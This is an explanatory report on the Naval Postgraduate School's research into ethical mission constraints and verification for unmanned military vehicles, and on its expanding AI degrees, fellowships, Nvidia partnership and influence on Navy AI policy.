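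Neither vehicle had ethical limits in its mission software. When the researchers began adding them in the early 2010s, they found that success and failure were not enough, so they gave each step a third possible result, a "constraint" (later called an "exception"). It can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot determine whether it has succeeded. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) charts a rescue using these three results. The vehicle launches and goes to the sailor's best known position, then searches if that position is uncertain. After finding the sailor, it tracks them until the rescue and then returns. If an unexpected problem occurs, the vehicle goes to a final step, where it halts and waits for orders.

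Eight steps with three results each give at most 6,561 combinations (3 to the power of 8), which a computer can go through quickly. Loops would make the number unlimited, so a repeating step needs a stopping condition, such as a time limit or low power.

The checking then goes as follows:

1. Planners write the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a fixed vocabulary that both people and programs can read.
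2. Software checks the form of the orders, for example that nothing is missing and that the numbers are within permitted limits.
3. Another program breaks the orders into short statements about goals, constraints and vehicles, and compares them with an ontology, a formal description of how such things relate. This should catch contradictions and missing prerequisites, such as a task for a vehicle that lacks the equipment to do it.
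4. Planners run the mission in simulation, and a commander who understands the orders authorises them.

In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues explain that orders need to be compared with the ontology, as well as checked for form, because well-formed orders can still make no sense. The limits are familiar, such as areas to stay out of, time limits and a requirement to get permission before firing.

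Robert McGhee, the group's senior researcher, argued in 2016 that putting such limits into robots did not require better AI. His view is close to Lucas's, since the machine only has to keep to orders that a responsible person has understood.

### The hospital ship

In the hardest of the four scenarios in the 2020 report, an enemy tries to trick an American robot swarm into attacking a hospital ship, which is protected under the law of armed conflict. The enemy makes the ship appear to be transmitting a warship's signals.

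In one version, the swarm detects the threatening signals and attacks at once. The United States has committed a war crime, and the Navy would probably have to withdraw all its unmanned systems. In the other version, the swarm first tries to identify the ship as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and checks the signals against other information. It may not use lethal force until a person has confirmed the identification and given permission. Nobody does, so it holds its fire, reports the threat and starts looking for whoever is responsible.

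From the four scenarios, Brutzman and colleagues derived four levels at which the Navy could qualify a vehicle, much as it qualifies sailors for particular duties:

- **Basic:** the vehicle helps to save lives close to its commander, for example by staying with a sailor who has fallen overboard.
- **Intermediate:** it does so at long distance, for example by tracking a lifeboat over the horizon.
- **Advanced:** it can use lethal as well as lifesaving force on a long mission, showing restraint throughout, for example when it defends a merchant ship from pirates.
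- **Operational standard:** it can do this against an enemy who jams and deceives, with a person confirming what the target is and authorising any lethal force.

### What valid orders cannot guarantee

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders. But their checks apply to the orders, not to what the robot sees. Even if an order to fire only on enemy warships is free of contradictions, a vehicle may still mistake a hospital ship for a warship. The researchers accept that careful use of machine learning can help identify ships, but they do not want it to interpret the rules of engagement.

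In the example, a person catches the mistake, but that works only if the person has information the robot lacks. An operator who sees only the faked signals may well confirm the attack. The second swarm, unlike the first, also compares the signals with other information about the ship. That comparison might have prevented the attack by itself, so the example can't show how much the person adds.

Confirmation also needs a working link, and an enemy who can fake a warship's signals can probably jam a radio. If the robot holds its fire when it can't get confirmation, jamming is enough to keep it from firing. The 2020 report also allows a commander to give permission in advance. But a commander who does this before the deception starts has no chance to notice it, and a vehicle that then picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Waiting can also be dangerous. Brutzman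 and colleagues cite the destroyer USS Cole, which suicide attackers in a small, harmless-looking boat bombed in 2000, and say the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response.

The evidence in 2020 consisted of scenarios and simulations. The weapons maker Raytheon paid for the study, and Wu, one of its three authors, was a Raytheon engineer. The authors chose four unclassified scenarios to stand in for classified ones and drew the charts that led to the good and bad outcomes. Simulating a chart can reveal mistakes in it but cannot show how often a real vehicle would misread a real ship. The authors wanted demonstrations of the full method on every mission, followed by field experiments.

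In 2017 Brutzman, Blais and colleagues had already answered the objection about links, in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*. They argue that a person can supervise a robot ethically without constant contact, because the robot's orders include the limits on what it may do. Naval commanders have long worked this way with crews they cannot reach. The researchers also argue that an exhaustively tested chart allows one identifiable person to take legal and moral responsibility for the mission. The 2020 report adds digital signatures, so that a robot can verify who sent its orders, and a shared record that would reveal missing messages. These measures make it much clearer who is responsible, which was Sparrow's worry, but they do little to prevent misidentification.

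Later work has mostly extended the testing of charts. In December 2020 Jon Cefalu, a programmer, demonstrated software that ran every variation of a mission and detected endless loops. He also connected the pirate scenario to AI Dungeon, a text game built on the language model GPT-3, which improvised the other side's moves. Some of its replies were outlandish. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2021) were still "building to perform field experimentation".

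The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a project page whose latest dated entry is from March 2022, lists no live trial. The mission queries published there list a mission's steps and branches, find its starting step and detect steps that lead back to themselves. Checking that the necessary ethical constraints are present is a task for "future queries". Until those exist, a mission without its most important restriction could pass all the published queries, and the commander reading the orders would have to catch the omission.

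### Monterey Phoenix

Operators, aircraft and their surroundings can each behave as expected and still cause problems when they interact. Monterey Phoenix, a modelling method that Mikhail Auguston developed at the school, is meant to find these problems before anyone builds or flies anything. It is unrelated to the Phoenix submarine.

The user describes separately what each participant can do, as a set of events. Some events include others, and some must come before others. The user then adds rules for how the participants interact, such as that nobody can receive a message before someone has sent it. The software generates every sequence of events that the model allows, up to a limit called the scope, which restricts how often an event can repeat or how many aircraft take part. In a fight between two swarms with one aircraft each, for example, there are four outcomes: both survive, both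 are lost, or either one survives alone. In an example from Giammarco (2018), a model at scope three produced 224 scenarios without the interaction rules and six with them.

The number of sequences grows very quickly with the scope, so users usually stop at about three. They rely on the "small scope hypothesis", which holds that most flaws in a design appear in small examples. *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016) cites an earlier test by Giammarco with a different tool, in which scope 20 revealed no behaviour absent at scope three. That is encouraging, but a problem that arises only when five aircraft compete for the same radio channel would not show up with three.

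Revill modelled a swarm searching for people in distress, and added failures such as a lost radio link or a broken autopilot. One was "bingo fuel", the point at which an aircraft has just enough fuel left to get home. Under the model's rule, an aircraft that reached this point flew back, but Revill found sequences in which an aircraft located a possible survivor and then immediately left for home. The model was working as written, but the rule gave the aircraft priority over the person. Revill proposed letting the operator keep the aircraft there, even if that meant losing it, or sending a neighbouring aircraft to take over.

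*Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017) describes an aircraft that reaches bingo fuel, the level at which it must head home, then finds a new target, starts tracking it and may crash. Giammarco suggests three rules. The aircraft could report the target's location and continue home, ask the operator for permission to track it, or track only targets it had found before fuel ran low. The software can produce the sequence of events, but people have to decide which behaviour is unwanted, and that depends on whether the mission matters more than the aircraft.

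Monterey Phoenix also cannot generate an event that nobody put in the model. Revill describes a 2010 military demonstration in which a large sea hawk attacked and disabled a small unmanned aircraft. Someone modeling that flight would have had to include birds to predict the attack.

### Handing work to machines that learn

Two people can manage a swarm only if they are willing to leave much of the work to it. Five Army officers measured this willingness in an experiment at the school under Lawrence Shattuck, who specializes in human systems integration, the study of how to fit equipment to its users. *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) describes how twenty officers each fought a simulated forest fire with an automated assistant, which was really a person following a script. The assistant became more capable over three rounds, and in the later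 rounds participants could give it several tasks in a single message.

Participants handed over significantly more tasks once they could bundle them, but allowing still larger bundles made no significant further difference. They sent about as many messages as before, and their reported workload did not fall. The researchers concluded that better automation may reduce workload less than designers expect. However, the scenarios became harder as the assistant improved, so the assistant may have handled the extra work. The main results measure delegation, which is related to trust but not the same, since busy people may delegate to a machine they distrust.

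Delegation is riskier when the machine has learned its behaviour. Researchers could check every branch of the Aries missions, but they can't check every response of a neural network to an almost unlimited range of sonar or camera data. A recent NPS poster, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, proposes a framework for programmes that build unmanned underwater vehicles. Managers would write down what the AI must and must not do, and trace each requirement to a test. The framework comes from a qualitative study that drew on government reports, purchasing guidance and technical research but did not test a learning system. Under the retesting rule in Directive 3000.09, an armed swarm that retrained on data from every mission could need new tests after each one.

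## AI teaching and the school's part in Pentagon AI policy

Officers who buy, test or command systems that learn need to know how those systems fail. NPS has taught AI for decades, mainly as part of computer science. Since 2025 it has expanded this teaching quickly, with a fellowship for Marines, a research centre backed by the chipmaker Nvidia and a one-year master's degree. Over the same period, the Pentagon's leaders have told their whole department to become "AI-first".

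### A master's degree in one year

The school announced the degree in December 2025 and planned to start teaching it in July 2026. In May, Edwards (2026) reported in *Naval Postgraduate School Unveils AI Master’s Degree Program* that the first class would be 20 sailors and Marines from Naval Information Forces, the command that trains and equips the Navy's specialists in intelligence, communications and cyber operations. Its commander, Vice Admiral Michael Vernazza, set the course up as a pilot. The command is sponsoring the first class and choosing the jobs that graduates will fill. In those jobs, they are to explain to colleagues what AI can and cannot do and help their units adopt it. The class cannot graduate before mid-2027, so it is too early to judge how well this works.

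According to the Naval Postgraduate School (2025), applicants need a degree in computer science or a related field, above-average grades in mathematics and at least one earlier course in AI. People with other technical degrees may apply if they can show experience in programming, probability, databases and several other subjects, but may have to take a refresher quarter first.

The school describes the degree as 21 courses in four quarters, but its timetable has only 17 course slots in those quarters, including the thesis or project. The other four courses are refreshers. The school planned no refresher quarter for the 2026 class, so those students would take 17 courses. Later classes can take the refresher courses in the summer and begin the main programme in the autumn.

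The school has already renamed the degree the Master of Science in Super Intelligence, but every taught course except the hackathon and a mathematics refresher has kept its number. The new name follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. The Navy was one of the first services to require the new term, according to Simkins's *A ‘super’ rebrand* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines that are more capable than people. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the order does not reflect a technical advance or change existing rules on AI.

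### What the students learn

The Naval Postgraduate School's current catalogue entry for the degree, *Super Intelligence*, lists four courses that all students must take. One covers deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Another covers running AI on equipment in the field instead of in a distant data centre, and the other two cover what can go wrong with AI.

The course Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning covers attacks on the AI itself. An enemy might slip misleading examples into a system's training data, or disguise an object so that the system misidentifies it. The faked warship signals in the school's hospital-ship scenario are a similar trick. The fourth compulsory course is Trustworthy and Responsible AI. Across the degree, students are supposed to learn to recognise biased data, evaluate a model's explanations of its results, and apply the Pentagon's ethical principles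 for AI.

They also learn several ways to measure a model's errors, including precision and recall. Suppose software examines 100 ships, of which ten are warships. It labels twelve as warships and is right about nine of them:

- Its precision is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent, because three of the twelve ships it labelled are not warships.
- Its recall is 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent, because it missed one warship.
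- Its overall accuracy is 96 per cent, because it classified 96 of the 100 ships correctly.

An officer who hears only the last figure might trust the software to choose targets, even though a quarter of the ships it picked would be the wrong ones.

The degree also has links with the school's robotics research. Duane Davis, who worked on the swarm contests and on checking robots' orders, is the degree's academic associate and approves students' electives. A course on ontologies and theorem proving teaches methods related to those Brutzman's group uses to look for contradictions in a mission. Other teaching is about using AI to fight, and the school's 2025 description includes adding "lethality and deterrence" to applications such as targeting and battle management.

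Devoting two compulsory courses out of 17 to failure is a serious commitment to the subject. The school would need to test its graduates' decisions to find out whether the courses make officers more careful.

### Longer and shorter courses

The one-year degree suits a small group who already know computer science. The school has other courses for everyone else:

| Course | Length | Intended students |
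|---|---|---|
| Master's in computer science, specialising in AI | 36 courses in eight quarters | Officers from a broad range of backgrounds |
| Master's in AI | Four quarters, plus a refresher if needed | People with a background in computer science |
| Certificate in AI for military use | Four courses, one per quarter | Military and federal staff with any bachelor's degree |
| Workshop for Navy supply staff | One day | Employees with no special training |

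According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Graduate Certificate in Super (formerly Artificial) Intelligence for Military Use*, the certificate aims to help people make good decisions about buying and using AI. It takes about 360 hours over a year, and students can take it remotely and do not have to program. The last course covers testing, legal issues and attacks on machine learning. Tuition is free for active-duty sailors and Marines and costs most others $3,500. Contractors are not eligible. The school warns that people deployed on ships usually lack the time for a course.

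In 2022 the school also developed a short course for defence leaders, "Leading Data and AI-enabled Organizations", with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Mathias Kolsch, a computer scientist who leads the course for NPS, says in the school's *NPS Launches New Master's in Artificial Intelligence Focused on Warfighter Needs* that leaders must understand the technology's limitations as well as its potential. A senior official who never trains a model may still decide whether thousands of people use one, so a few days of teaching for senior officials could matter more than a much longer course for a junior officer.

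### Five Marines and their problems

Marine Corps fellows start with a problem from their own command instead of a syllabus. The first five, chosen from applicants, began in August 2025 and spent five months on their problems with help from the school's faculty and industry. Christopher Paul, who holds the Marine Corps chair for information at NPS, modelled the programme on an Air Force fellowship at MIT. The fellows presented their results in Monterey on 14 January 2026, when the second group was about to start.

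One of them, Corporal Joe Sadler, works in a battalion maintenance facility at Camp Pendleton in California, where people spend a good deal of time on the paperwork for each repair. Sadler set out to build an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An "agentic" layer of software around the model would let it carry out steps in the process as well as answer questions.

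In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Inaugural USMC-NPS AI Fellowship Advances AI Workforce, Applications*, Paul says the idea could save significant time and effort, but the account has no measurements to support this. A test would have to time the same paperwork with and without the tool, including the time Marines spent checking and correcting its output. It would also have to count errors, since a wrong part number or a missed inspection could waste more time than the tool had saved.

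The account gives a performance figure for only one project, a tool that Captain Stephen Steckler worked on for the Marine Corps unit that tests new equipment, including for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Testers spend much of their time trying known attacks, and the tool is meant to automate some of this so that they can invent new ones. It combines existing security programs, which testers use by instructing a language model in ordinary English, and it runs on computers with no outside connection.

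The school reports an overall accuracy of 93.3 per cent for Steckler's tool, or about one error in fifteen. It does not explain what counted as correct, how many cases there were, or how well human testers did on the same work. If, for example, the figure is for single steps and errors are independent, a ten-step test would be entirely correct only about half the time. If most of the equipment had no serious weakness, a tool could score well while missing the few serious ones.

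The fellowship is also meant to train people, and five Marines who have tried to build something useful probably understand AI better than they would after a lecture. Steckler advised the next group to choose a problem of manageable size and to ask early for whatever takes longest to get. Colonel Pedro Ortiz, who represents the Marine Corps Software Factory, said he could imagine the unit turning prototypes into finished software in the future. In January 2026, getting these projects to other units was still a hope.

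### Rondeau, the Task Force and Nvidia

This expansion has taken place under Ann Rondeau, the school's president since January 2019. In early 2025 the school set up an AI Task Force under Randy Pugh, a retired Marine colonel who was then its vice provost for warfare studies. The Task Force works on education, military problems and the computing equipment that both require. It and the school's academic council sped up work on the new master's degree. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Leadership* page now lists Captain Michael Owen in Pugh's former post and Strawser, the philosopher who defended drones, as chair of defense analysis.

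The school turned to Nvidia, a major maker of AI chips, for equipment. In December 2024 the two signed a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a government laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results. The NPS Foundation's *Accelerating AI at NPS* describes an Nvidia technology centre that opened at the school in 2025, with hardware for both classified and unclassified work. Nvidia, Dell and Sterling Computers donated the infrastructure to run it.

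The largest item is a DGX GB300 supercomputer, which Edwards values at $15 million. It is meant to serve more than 1,500 resident students and 600 faculty members, for work ranging from mission planning to disaster recovery. The Foundation expected it to be running by the end of 2025, but its *July 2026 News Roundup* (2026) dates the commissioning to July 2026, about seven months late and in the month the new degree was due to start.

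The Foundation has promised up to $2 million for AI at the school, including funding for mentors, technicians and laboratory equipment. It also gave $825,000 to seven teams of faculty and students. One team is developing AI to aim high-energy lasers, which could help ships defend themselves against the kind of drone swarm CRUSER was considering in 2011. Another is working on aircraft maintenance tools that don't need a network connection.

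A third team is designing the guidance for a low-cost missile using a "digital twin", a detailed computer model that lets engineers test changes before building anything. The Foundation describes this as work on autonomous weapons. Whether the missile would count as one under Directive 3000.09 depends on whether a person or the missile selects the target. Simulation would let the team try thousands of engagements cheaply, but it cannot replace the realistic tests that the directive requires, because a model may leave out conditions that would disrupt the real missile's guidance.

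The partnership gives students equipment that the school would struggle to afford. It also gives Nvidia an advantage, because officers who learned with its machines, training materials and simulation software may later advise the Navy on what to buy. There is no sign that this has influenced a purchase, but because the school teaches people to choose AI systems, it has good reason to show them competing products too.

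### Urgency and doubt

Official statements about the new courses stress urgency. The defence secretary told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". Vernazza wants the technology across the fleet, and Gurminder Singh, who chairs the school's computer science department, speaks of a race with China. Singh favours a one-year degree, arguing that the military needs this expertise soon and that a two-year course takes officers away from their units for twice as long.

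Kolsch, who will help teach the degree, wants students to understand the risk of trusting AI's output. Mie Augier, a professor at the school, and Jamie Porchia take this warning further in *AI in Military Education*, an article published in November 2026. They begin with hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce, and recall a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They also cite a Stanford finding that models hallucinated more than 70 per cent of the time, but note that the rate depends on the task, so an officer cannot use it to predict how often a current tool will be wrong about, for example, fuel consumption.

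Their main concern is what happens to people who use AI that works. When students hand the effort of thinking to a machine, which researchers call cognitive offloading, they may produce better essays while learning less. Augier and Porchia take three more specific dangers from a medical paper:

- **Never-skilling:** a person relies on AI from the start and never learns the skill.
- **Mis-skilling:** a person picks up the machine's mistakes and repeats them.
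- **Deskilling:** a person who once had the skill loses it through lack of practice.

A military planner who always starts from an AI draft may get little practice with the confusing and incomplete information that commanders face in war. This would matter most if an enemy cut the network and the planner lost access to the AI. It would also weaken the human judgment that the Pentagon's weapons policy depends on, because a person who cannot do the task without the AI is less able to notice when it is wrong.

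The evidence for these dangers comes mostly from universities, medicine and other professions, and Augier and Porchia do not report a test of whether officers who use AI become worse at planning without it. NPS could quite easily run such a test by teaching two groups of officers to plan an operation, one with AI and one without, and then having both plan another operation by hand.

Augier and Porchia think teachers should bring AI into classrooms deliberately, in ways that keep students thinking. Pugh similarly wants computers to take over routine tasks so that people can spend their time on hard problems. But it is difficult to decide what counts as routine. Maintenance paperwork is a chore for an experienced mechanic, but a new one may learn which parts fail, and why, by writing up the repairs. The school's forest-fire experiment also suggested that handing over tasks doesn't always free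 time for thinking.

### Orders down, people and ideas back

Much of the school's AI work begins with an instruction or an offer of money from higher authorities. CRUSER, for example, began with an order from the Navy's under secretary. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary issued a memorandum that demanded an "AI-first" force. On 24 February the school taught an introductory AI workshop for a Navy supply command in Philadelphia, and it taught another in Mechanicsburg the next day. *Naval Postgraduate School Provides AI Workshop for NAVSUP WSS* (Jones, 2026) reports that the command wanted the course to build basic knowledge and ease employees' fears for their jobs.

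The workshop covered the history of AI, how it works, security and responsible use, and then had participants practice writing instructions for chatbots. One analyst expected it to help with reports and meeting agendas, which is a modest but plausible benefit. Jones gives no figures on what participants remembered or whether they worked differently afterwards.

The school's main contribution to the services is its graduates. In June 2026, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Stories Archive* credited Major Nickolas Mohr, who had completed a master's in computer science in September 2025, with bringing an AI-driven "decision advantage" to the 2nd Marine Logistics Group. A Navy officer who graduated in September 2026 had studied how AI could help find weaknesses in the Navy's cybersecurity. Graduates like these may influence what their units buy and how they use it, but this influence is hard to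 trace because commanders rarely record which adviser's education shaped a decision.

The leaders' course is probably the school's most direct route into central Pentagon policy, because the school developed it with the office in charge of AI adoption. But the school's accounts of the course and the fellowship don't identify any policy or purchase that changed as a result. Such changes have also become harder for outsiders to look for. Vincent found in November 2026 that the renamed office's website listed only two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

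The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the Navy had researched robotic and autonomous systems for several decades with "limited success" in turning the work into programmes that buy equipment for the fleet. Its auditors interviewed more than 200 officials. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is the public version of a classified report completed in March 2025.

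GAO blames the Navy's organisation much more than its science. Senior leaders changed often, and priorities changed with them. Separate offices manage aircraft, surface ships and submarines, and in each office robot programmes compete with large traditional programmes for money and get little of it. This especially hurts technology that many kinds of vehicle could share, such as sensors and control software, because no single office sees the whole need. A common language for giving robots orders, like the one NPS developed, would face the same problem.

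The Navy also fixed the requirements for its largest unmanned ships and submarines early, as it would for a traditional warship. GAO found that this led to long delays and made it hard to adapt the vessels as needs changed. Successful companies build a version, let users try it and revise the design. But GAO also found that the Navy's growing number of experiments was helping it work out how to use robots and what to ask for. That supports the idea behind events such as JIFX, although GAO did not mention NPS or assess its work.

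The Navy agreed with GAO's recommendations and later in 2025 put one executive in charge of buying robotic and autonomous systems, which GAO says may address the problems. If it does, a good prototype from Monterey will have a clearer route to the fleet. Training more officers in AI will give the Navy better-informed people to write requirements and run programmes, but unless the problems are fixed, they will still have to get money from offices that focus mainly on crewed ships, submarines and aircraft.
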